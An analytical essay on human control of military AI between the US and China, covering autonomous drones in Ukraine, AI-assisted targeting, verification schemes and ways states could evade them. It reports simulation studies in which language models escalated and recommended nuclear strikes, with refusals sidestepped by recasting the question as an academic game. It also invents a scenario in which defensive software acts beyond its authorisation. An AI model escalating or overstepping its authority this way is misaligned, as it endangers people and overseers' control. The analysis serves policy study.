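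Biological weapons are a closer parallel to military AI when breaches are hidden. Laboratories that make vaccines look much like those that make weapons, as commercial AI projects look much like military ones, and the Soviet Union broke a treaty for years while outsiders could prove little. The American response is a weaker guide. Washington could ignore the Soviet lead in germ weapons because it had better ways to deter an attack, but an air force that expected to lose a battle over Taiwan without autonomous drones might not feel able to wait. The suspected deception operation is still relevant, since a government that hints at a secret autonomous capability to unsettle its rival could convince that rival that a limit has already been broken.

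A confrontation over Taiwan might resemble Able Archer, the 1983 NATO exercise, because one side's drone exercise could look like preparation for an attack. Both the Soviet Union and the United States had officers that year who could decide that a warning was wrong. One of them, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, judged that an alarm about incoming American missiles was false. Exercises with autonomous weapons could leave less time for such a judgement. But historians disagree about Able Archer, so it is poor evidence of how close a similar confrontation would come to war.

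Poison gas is the most encouraging precedent, but it is a better guide to a promise about nuclear launch, which neither side much wants to break, than to one about drones. Drones that choose their own targets could be useful, and they would not contaminate the ground for the troops behind them. Churchill also assumed, when he threatened to retaliate, that he would know if Germany had used gas. An American president who made the same threat about autonomous weapons would first have to find out whether a human had approved the shot.

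## What a state gains and risks by removing human control

Crossing a red line here means using a weapon that attacks without human approval. How much a state should fear a rival doing this depends on what the rival gains by it. In the invented example above, the best policy changed completely as that gain rose. An American president who could not find out whether a human had approved a Chinese drone strike would have less to worry about if approval made little difference to the fighting.

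Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to act faster, to keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, and to fight in larger numbers than human operators could handle. The wars in Ukraine and Iran offer some evidence on each claim.

### What the software decides in Ukraine

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone flying towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that no pilot was steering it. Russian operators had programmed it to fly to the gas station, where its software would pick the object to hit, most likely a propane tank.

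The evidence is wreckage that Ukrainian investigators collected. The drones had no antennas, which rules out steering by radio but not flight to preset coordinates. Their contents are stronger evidence of autonomy: a camera, a cheap Nvidia minicomputer, stored terrain images for navigation, and code that, according to Ukrainian officials, showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the Times's photographs were its product. But Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the account of the code comes from one side in the war.

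Even if every detail of Kramer's account is right, people made part of the decision. In that account, Russian operators selected the gas station and the drone hit a wall on the way. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) instead describes the drone as independently selecting and striking the station. Under Directive 3000.09, the drone would arguably count as semi-autonomous if its target was the station and as autonomous if its target was the tank.

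Ukraine is testing similar systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, said its forces were trying out drones in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, relays a New Scientist interview in which the Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi said that autonomous drones might have killed people in a test about two years before, though this is only one developer's account. Before the July strike, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from interviews with more than a dozen people that no drone yet navigated, found, selected and struck targets entirely without a pilot. The Turkish news site Anews notes that public information often doesn't make clear what role humans played in a particular attack.

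### Attacks that survive jamming

Most of the AI on Ukrainian drones works only in the last stage of an attack. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край* relays an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons from the fighting for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He describes a function called target lock. A person finds a target on the video feed and marks it. Software then follows the target through the camera and corrects the drone's course, so the drone can finish the attack if the link fails. Jamming can break the link, and so can a steep dive if the drone uses a Starlink satellite terminal.

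Target lock restores much of the effectiveness that drones lose to jamming, and a human still chooses the target. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. With either method, a state loses little by keeping human approval, as long as the operator sees the target before losing contact.

A state gains more from removing human approval at long range, where the link to the drone may fail before anyone has seen a target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said an operator can guide a drone to the right area and leave it to search. He still expected armies to need operators for years, because a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might develop an error and threaten civilians or its own side. UNN also reports the claim that AI selects and recognises targets in practically every long-range strike on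 Russian supply lines that Ukrainian units publicise. That is hard to reconcile with Zhluktenko's account, unless "selects" means picking one truck on a road that a person had already chosen.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, shows the gain most clearly. Ukraine said that it hit 41 aircraft, and that drones that lost their signal used AI to follow their planned routes and detonated when they detected their targets. But planners had chosen the bases beforehand, and parked bombers are easy targets because they are large, still and far from civilians. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the country's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. They have probably improved since, though a Russian drone that crashed into a wall on its way to a gas station suggests that Russia's are still unreliable.

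### Numbers beyond what operators can handle

Fedorov says drones now account for more than 95 percent of strikes on the battlefield (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure covers all drones, most of which have pilots. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and the pilots have become prime targets, so both armies have good reason to want each person to handle more drones.

A state can cut the number of people it needs to operate drones without giving up human approval of targets. Suppose an army sends 1,000 drones on 20-minute flights. If each needs a pilot throughout, the army needs 1,000 pilots. If software does the flying and searching, and a person spends 30 seconds checking each target, the checks take about eight hours of work in total, which 25 people could do in the 20 minutes. Automating the flying and searching would therefore save 975 people, and removing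 the human checks would save only 25 more.

The invented numbers are based on drones finding targets at a steady rate and a video link that works each time. If 300 drones find targets in the same minute, 25 people cannot keep up, and if the enemy jams the link, they cannot see the targets at all. So the case for unsupervised swarms is mostly the earlier argument about jamming, plus the problem of sudden peaks in demand.

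Few tests of the advantage exist outside Ukraine. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in fights between companies of troops (*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, December 2020). Such a game can show how commanders might use the vehicles but not how well the vehicles would work, because the researchers had to write that into the rules.

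### Faster targeting with a person still approving

"We need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making," Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AP. According to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026), Ukraine uses AI to help plan operations and analyse data on Russian missile attacks, and Tsvok expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, as each side joins its AI systems into one network.

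The American campaign against Iran shows how much faster an army can become this way. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that uses AI to sort intelligence and propose targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web.

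So the documented gain in Iran came from software that finds and proposes targets, and neither country's rules on autonomous weapons forbid such software. That gain is poor evidence for removing human approval. At a thousand targets a day, 20 officers working in parallel around the clock would have almost half an hour for each target. Nobody has published how many people checked the targets, how long they took, or how often they rejected one.

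### Where speed decides the outcome

A sea-skimming missile flying just below the speed of sound appears on a warship's radar roughly 27 kilometres away and arrives about 90 seconds later. A crew facing one such missile might approve the shot, but a crew facing 20 could not approve every shot in time, so the ship's survival would depend on automation. Drones such as the Shahed are far slower, but they can arrive by the hundred. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes targeting software for drones, says that a computer can detect a target sooner than a person and react more nimbly. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC that a fully automatic interceptor did not exist yet, although some devices had parts of one.

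Both countries' declared limits already allow supervised defences of this kind, so the military gain from speed is greatest where the limits forbid least.

A fight over Taiwan is harder to judge. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so an invasion ship moving at 15 knots would take nearly five hours to cross it, which is ample time for a person to approve an attack. But both sides would try to jam radio links and disable satellites, which could keep that approval from reaching the drones. If American or Taiwanese forces lost contact for most of those five hours, drones that could pick out warships by themselves might matter a great deal. China would have the same reason to want drones that could find missile launchers on the island. A drone over the strait would also have to tell its many merchant ships and fishing boats apart from a landing force that might include civilian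 ferries.

Speed matters least for nuclear use. A state whose forces can survive a first strike, such as one with missiles on hidden submarines, can wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate under human orders. Its command system has to survive too, and Shanahan lists survivability among the requirements for the American system. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, partly because a state can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks.

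The strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that new missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system. This worry applies more to China, whose smaller arsenal is more exposed to a first strike. But an automated system could launch on a false alarm and start the war it is meant to deter, while more submarines or mobile missiles would reduce the danger of a first strike without that risk. Chinese leaders also have a political reason to keep the launch decision themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than others to hand such power to anyone or anything else.

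### Misidentification

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On March 23 a battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On April 2 another Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) reports that the unit was reacting to a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

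The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. People were present during both failures, and a person approved the shot at the Tornado. The incidents are therefore evidence against automation, but they don't support the view that having a human in the loop is enough.

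Even a small error rate can kill friendly crews when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose that during a campaign a radar tracks 10,000 friendly flights and ten enemy missiles, and its software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. It will produce about ten false alarms, as many as the real missiles. The same software would look excellent in a test where half the objects were missiles.

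This problem is worse for an autonomous drone over a city, because civilians outnumber targets and some of them look like targets. Kramer also reports the opposing argument that a weapon able to observe its target before striking should be safer than an artillery shell, which cannot. That comparison is fair when the alternative is a shell. But if the alternative is a drone with target lock and an operator, the autonomous drone removes the operator's check without getting a better view of the target.

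### Approval that is only a formality

The deadliest error in the Iran campaign, an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, happened in a process that kept people involved. Newsweek reported that American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India, and Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. If the officials are right about the cause, somebody approved a bad target without the time, information or inclination to question it.

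Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the same Brookings collection as Xiao, warns that in many systems with a human nominally in or on the loop, the person provides only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". He wants governments to be able to demonstrate that the control is real, but commanders may not want real human control. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has heard some of them ask for a system that would take in wargame results and tell them the solution in a crisis, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*.

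An officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds adds little safety, and a rival that removes the officer gains little speed. There is therefore less difference than it seems between keeping a red line on human control and breaching it. A state whose own human control had already worn away could find that its enemy's breach had changed almost nothing on the battlefield.

### An automated response mistaken for an attack

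When both sides rely on automated systems, one side's software can react to the other's before anyone understands what is happening. In the Brookings collection, Melanie Sisson divides a military crisis caused by AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Her model is abstract, but it fits the danger Jiang Tianjiao raised, that one country could mistake the other's cyber defence for an attack. The details below are invented.

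Software acting without human control could initiate a conflict by mistake. For example, during a standoff over Taiwan, a criminal might break into an American military network through a server in China, producing traffic that resembles a Chinese operation. Sisson's model separates technical failures, such as errors in an AI model or a distorted signal, from government uses that disrupt or destroy something, whether on purpose, by accident or without authority. This case combines them, since the software misjudges who is attacking and then acts without authorisation.

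The American software blocks the intruder, which it could safely do a thousand times a day. It then disables the server, following its instructions to stop the source of the intrusion.

The server also carries data for China's missile warning system, so Chinese officers lose some of their warning data in the middle of a crisis. The American software has no way to detect the server's other uses. Sun notes that conventional and nuclear forces often share missiles, bombers and satellite links, and that separating them is often technically infeasible.

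Chinese officers have to decide whether the Americans are blinding them before a first strike. They may raise the alert level of their missile forces, or their own software may already have struck back at the American network, and American officers will see that counterattack as unprovoked.

Requiring a person's approval before the software reaches into somebody else's network would break this chain without weakening the defense much. The software could still block an intruder at home in milliseconds without approval, and disabling a foreign server can usually wait ten minutes. Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary of defense, proposes in the Brookings collection that both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. That pledge would have failed here, because the Americans did not know that they were interfering. Sisson's proposal, that only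 a human may start such an attack, would have worked only if it covered any foreign server whose purpose was unknown.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a similar dilemma in open war. A state will want to attack its rival's algorithms, but blinding the rival completely might set off a system like the Soviet "dead hand", which was designed to launch nuclear weapons quickly and automatically.

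### Games with human players

In the best-known wargame on the subject, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), players fought a conflict with AI and autonomous systems that they could set to different levels of autonomy. They used those settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that they had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an enemy's attempts to de-escalate.

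This result matters for a Taiwan crisis because a player who hands control to machines to look determined also makes an accident more likely. But it comes from an exploratory game whose designers chose how fast the systems acted and what they could do. The game shows that the mechanism is plausible, but it cannot be used to estimate how often such accidents would occur.

In a more recent Hoover game, Washington staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese military leaders in an imagined Taiwan crisis set in May 2026. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, by a journalist who took part, describes an AI-enabled defensive system pushing the crisis out of control. The organisers had scripted this, so the near-war is evidence of what specialists worry about. The players were Americans guessing how Chinese generals would think.

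CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, however, concludes that the balance of AI capabilities between two nuclear powers is unlikely to affect how risky escalation looks to them, although it will change which targets they choose. If so, a lead in AI may be less dangerous than how each side connects its AI systems to weapons.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024 researchers have also put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two of the early studies. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same US-China crisis to models and national security experts, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

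Payne set three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Sometimes the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

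No model gave way or withdrew in the games, though they sometimes reduced the violence. They rarely launched an all-out nuclear attack, but they showed little reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, so if people behave as the models did, a display of strength is more likely to provoke a rival than to restrain it. Deadlines also changed which models won. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 percent without a deadline to 33 percent with one.

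Jensen and Atalan describe a larger test in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Across 66,473 data points, the Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time. In a follow-up study of seven models, DeepSeek, also Chinese, recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10 percent of crisis scenarios. The American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory as Qwen2 in the first test, and more so than DeepSeek, although Jensen and Atalan present escalation mainly as a problem with Chinese models.

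One reason not to treat these results as forecasts is that the scenarios can reward escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two invented countries compete over a resource called "oranium". Only one has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys the other and wins the game, so a model that launches is following the rules. Another reason is that several of the nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, and took part only when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

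The models' answers also change with details that should not matter. That study changed only the language of the prompt, and the rest of its title advises asking in Japanese to avoid a nuclear recommendation. If so, the percentages in such studies depend on the wording as well as the model and the scenario. They are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Choosing the tougher option 45 percent of the time might be reckless or sensible, depending on the scenarios, and of the studies described here, only that of Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts.

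The studies are also dated, since newer models have replaced every one that Payne and CSIS named. More importantly, neither government says it would let a chatbot command its forces. Models are more likely to be used as advisers in a crisis. Carnegie Endowment (2024) explored this possibility by asking experts to imagine one helping the National Security Council during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The studies are a good reason to test such an adviser thoroughly before anyone relies on it, but they provide little evidence of what a president would do with its advice.

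### What each red line would cost

CNAS (2025) argues that the nuclear risk of a particular use of AI depends on the role of humans, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. A government deciding whether to keep a red line also has to know what it would lose by keeping it, and that loss varies widely from one red line to another.

| Red line | Military cost of keeping it | Main reason |
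|---|---|---|
| No machine decides to use nuclear weapons | Very low for a state whose forces can survive a first strike | People can wait for proof and still retaliate |
| Only a human starts a cyberattack on nuclear command or vital infrastructure | Low | Defence of one's own network can stay automatic |
| A human authorises any use of weapons in peacetime encounters | Low, if missile defence is exempt | Both sides want to avoid an accidental war |
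| A human checks each target that software proposes | Moderate | It takes trained staff and time |
| A human approves each shot in missile defence | Very high | Missiles arrive too fast and too many at once |
| No weapon searches for its own targets after losing contact | High in long-range, heavily jammed fighting, low elsewhere | Target lock works only once a person has seen the target |

Kahl suggested the rule for peacetime encounters, such as one country's aircraft intercepting the other's. His wording covers "any weapons employment", which would include a ship shooting down a missile fired at it by mistake. States would otherwise give up little by making this promise, but no captain would keep it without an exemption for such self-defense.

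Checking software-proposed targets is worth more than its place in the table suggests, because it should prevent errors like Minab. This mostly requires staff, whom an army can hire and train before a war. The army can do little about wartime pressure, so a rule that sets a minimum time or number of reviewers for each target would be harder to ignore than one that only calls for human judgment.

An army gives up a lot if it renounces weapons that search for targets while out of contact with their operators. McAuliffe, in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. That has not happened yet in Ukraine, but jamming keeps strengthening the incentive to remove human control. A promise never to use such weapons is the one either the United States or China would most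 want to break in a war over Taiwan. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. A ban limited to weapons that target people would restrict an army much less, because its drones could still search for ships, radars and armoured vehicles. But it would not have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia killed by a weapon that was apparently looking for a propane tank.

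## Whether a breach could be detected, and what could stand in for detection

The promises a state would most want to break in a war are the ones its rival would most want to check. But inspectors who could confirm that the state is keeping such a promise might also learn how to defeat that state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. Crossing a red line here means fielding or using a forbidden system, and the proposed checks differ for each.

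### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman find that the usual explanation for the lack of arms control, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could prove that it was not arming by letting the other side inspect it. States refuse because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns things that would help an attacker. A workable deal therefore has to reveal enough to make cheating likely to fail without giving the inspecting side a dangerous advantage, and sometimes no amount of inspection does both.

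Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. In their account, Iraq had nothing to hide but expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without them. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which their spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could watch from outside.

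Coe and Vaynman also express the problem as a formula. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a state that could arm in secret will keep to a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, G is what the state gains by arming successfully instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

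Suppose S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 0.2. The right side is then 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the deal holds only if τ is at least 0.625. A rival whose satellites and spies would notice 40 percent of attempts would also need inspectors.

If an army can make its drones autonomous by loading new software, the chance of success is close to 1 and the cost is close to 0. The left side is then 10 however good the monitoring is, and the right side is 40, so no inspection system can save the deal. Monitoring helps only after cheating starts and before it succeeds, and a software update leaves almost no time for that.

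Coe and Vaynman did not build their model for this case. They assume that arming takes many rounds and that everyone finds out at once when it succeeds, whereas a rival might never notice a changed setting. They also assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm, but in the earlier invented example a false alarm was enough to break a limit that both sides wanted to keep. The calculation overstates how fast a side could cheat, because an army needs tests and training before it can rely on a new mode.

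The obstacle does not always prevent an agreement. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, uncertainty created by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

### Why an update can undo an inspection

The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles raised a similar problem, because the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The detector revealed little else, and experts on both sides could check its readings. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a neural network, but Fujimoto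 and Benz judge that the methods for doing so do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Even a perfect inspection of a drone's control program could go out of date. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that an army could load a version with autonomous attack soon after the inspectors left. He is a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985 and supports a ban on autonomous weapons, so this admission goes against his interest.

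A chip that ran only software approved by both sides would prevent this. But a state would then need its enemy's consent to change its weapons' software during a war, even to adapt to new jamming. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. That is sensible for civilian data centres, but physical access to weapons is what each side most wants to refuse.

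For these reasons, the most detailed recent assessment, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), rates the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after about five years of serious effort. It judges that states could learn to verify rules on computing in data centres in the same period.

### Sealed records of each attack

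*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) suggested checking what happened in each attack, since nobody can prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want a ban on autonomous weapons. Their proposed treaty would require a person to start every attack, except for some supervised missile defences, and each state to keep evidence that a person had done so.

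The control station would save a file containing what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state would keep this file. A device with a publicly known design, the "glass box", would then compute a hash of it, a short code that changes with any change to the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The glass box would store the hash with the time of the command and send both to a second glass box on the weapon, which would separately record when the weapon fired.

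Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hash codes from time to time. If they later suspected that a machine had attacked by itself, they would ask for the original file, compute its hash again and compare it with the code they had collected. A match would show that nobody had changed the file since the attack, and the times in the file would show whether a command came before the shot.

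Altmann's 2024 version adds a delay of months, probably not much more than a year, before inspectors read the files, so that the files no longer help the enemy. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones, such as those in which a weapon reacted faster than a person could or a swarm split into more groups than its operators could plausibly have directed.

The scheme reveals little during a war, though slightly more than its inventors suggest. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the codes would get only gibberish. But each code comes with a time, so a list of the codes and times would show how many attacks an army had made and when. States would also have to register every remotely operated weapon, and the files would later show the other side how good the weapons' cameras are.

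The simplest way for a state to evade the scheme is to keep some drones off the register. It could also have an operator press a button for every target the software proposes, which would produce a flawless but meaningless record of approval. Or it could hand over genuine records and leave others out. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes this weakness in a signed log for civilian AI systems. The log's developers found that every record in it can pass the check even when others are missing. The second glass box is meant to catch such omissions, but it can do so only if inspectors can get to the weapon. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to study cheating systematically.

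Jamming causes the most trouble, and it also gives armies their best reason to remove human approval. No one can recover the glass box from a drone that destroys itself, so Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before it hits. In Ukraine the link often fails at that point. If an operator chose a target and the drone finished the attack by itself, the station would have proof of the command but no data from the drone to confirm what it did. That record would look much like the record of an autonomous attack. States that broke the rules could therefore blame any missing data on jamming, and states that complied would face false accusations.

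In a later note, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that the logs would deter cheating if states combined them with routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases, and with their own intelligence. This is plausible for a long war, or for a state that cares about its reputation afterwards, but less convincing for a war over Taiwan, which one side might win before inspectors had asked for any files.

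### Witnessed tests

A state can also invite its rival to watch its weapons in operation. European countries have done this with conventional forces for decades under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency, and Altmann wants similar visits for remotely operated weapons. Observers could see whether drones wait for approval and how many operators a swarm needs.

Observers at an exercise could see a drone wait for human approval, but they would not learn whether it always has to, because the host could load software without the autonomous mode for the day of the visit. They would also see how far the drones fly and how they share targets, which would be useful to an enemy. The host would therefore be tempted to show an easy exercise that proved very little.

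Unannounced tests may be more informative. Gubrud and Altmann expect that any autonomous weapon good enough to matter in battle would need extensive trials in fully autonomous operation, which a state would find difficult to hide. This has probably become less true since 2013, because developers can do more of the work in simulation. A military would still want to see its drones find real ships at sea before relying on them. If both states had to announce large drone exercises in advance, an unannounced one would be a reason to ask questions, though not proof of a breach.

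### Limits on visible hardware and on where it goes

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and the fittings that hold weapons under a wing. Altmann thinks it is too late for that, since about 40 countries have armed drones. Limits on particular types could still work if an autonomous weapon needed a visible part that a remotely controlled one did not. So far, autonomous weapons seem instead to lack a part that remotely controlled ones have. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, but an inspector checking a stockpile could easily miss an antenna that a soldier could attach or remove.

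Limits on location come closer to the warship agreements of the interwar years. The United States and China could each agree to keep launchers for large drone swarms a certain distance from the Taiwan Strait, and verify compliance by satellite. That would expose little, because satellites already monitor the area. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that many arms control treaties forbid a party to interfere with the other side's monitoring. A US-China agreement could do the same.

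But small drones are easy to hide. Ukraine used trucks to conceal the drones that attacked Russian air bases in 2025. The limit would also apply to supervised drones, which neither country has promised to give up, and China could hardly keep its forces away from its own coast. A location limit is more realistic for large systems such as uncrewed ships, which satellites or patrol aircraft can find.

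### Checks on large-scale computing

Most papers from 2025 and 2026 on verifying AI agreements are about data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways to oversee AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They consider security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use, as well as whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If several of these worked at once, a party that cheated would have to defeat them all.

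These methods would catch a state that trained a very large model in breach of an agreement, but they would mostly miss the software in a drone. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses, and the Zaporizhzhia drones carried a cheap minicomputer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings holding only 15 percent. It looked only for large sites, so a government could find more.

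Some of the methods do carry over to weapons:

- Whistleblowers and interviews don't depend on the size of the system. Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available option, but their value depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. A soldier is unlikely to report a secret drone mode to a foreign enemy during a war.
- Chips that sign a record of the software they run could in principle show which program a drone had loaded. Each side would have to trust the chip, and Beijing would have little reason to believe one designed in California.
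- Random checks of sealed records work much like the glass boxes. Harack and colleagues suggest that a data centre could commit to the codes for all its outputs, after which the inspectors would pick some to examine. This would suit the servers that run targeting or hacking software better than it suits drones.

Sensors that measure power use and devices that tap the traffic between chips could also monitor those servers, but they make no sense on a small drone with one chip.

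### What this means for three red lines

The promise that no AI will decide to use nuclear weapons is close to impossible to check. An article in War on the Rocks notes that there would be no simple way to verify it even if every nuclear state made it. To prove that a person must approve each launch, a Chinese officer would have to show how the order travels from Xi to the missiles, and an American planner could use that knowledge to cut the order off. Even help with safety can look like a threat. When Washington considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear weapons, Pakistani officials feared that it might let Americans stop them from using those weapons, according to Harack and colleagues.

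But the nuclear promise may not need much checking, since a state with forces that can survive a first strike gains almost nothing by breaking it. Gubrud and Altmann list several bans that states regularly respect without any inspection, including the ban on blinding lasers. States can also make part of the nuclear promise visible. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI study by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), suggests banning uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons autonomously. Outsiders could at least watch for such vehicles, though the ban might have to cover any type that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, to stop states from relabelling nuclear vehicles as conventional.

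If a ban covered autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, the victim of a breach would usually notice the damage but might not know who caused it or whether a person gave the order. Sealed records could help show whether a person did, because a government could store the hash of an operator's command before a cyberattack and reveal the command later. But the command would probably show how the hackers got in, which would let the victim shut them out. A government could also record one official's advance approval of a whole campaign and leave the software to choose the targets.

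Prevention may work better than detection here. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that nuclear states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI in command systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. In the invented crisis described earlier, a firebreak could have protected the Chinese missile-warning server only if it had a list of such servers, and China would give the Pentagon a list of targets by supplying one. The rule suggested earlier, that a person must approve any action against a foreign system, would work without such a list.

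Detection is irrelevant to the pledge that no major operation will start without human approval, because any government accused of breaking it could produce a signed order. Depositing a sealed copy with a neutral party beforehand would show that the order was genuine, but it would also warn the enemy that something was about to happen. The glass boxes would have nothing useful to check unless the pledge also covered individual attacks.

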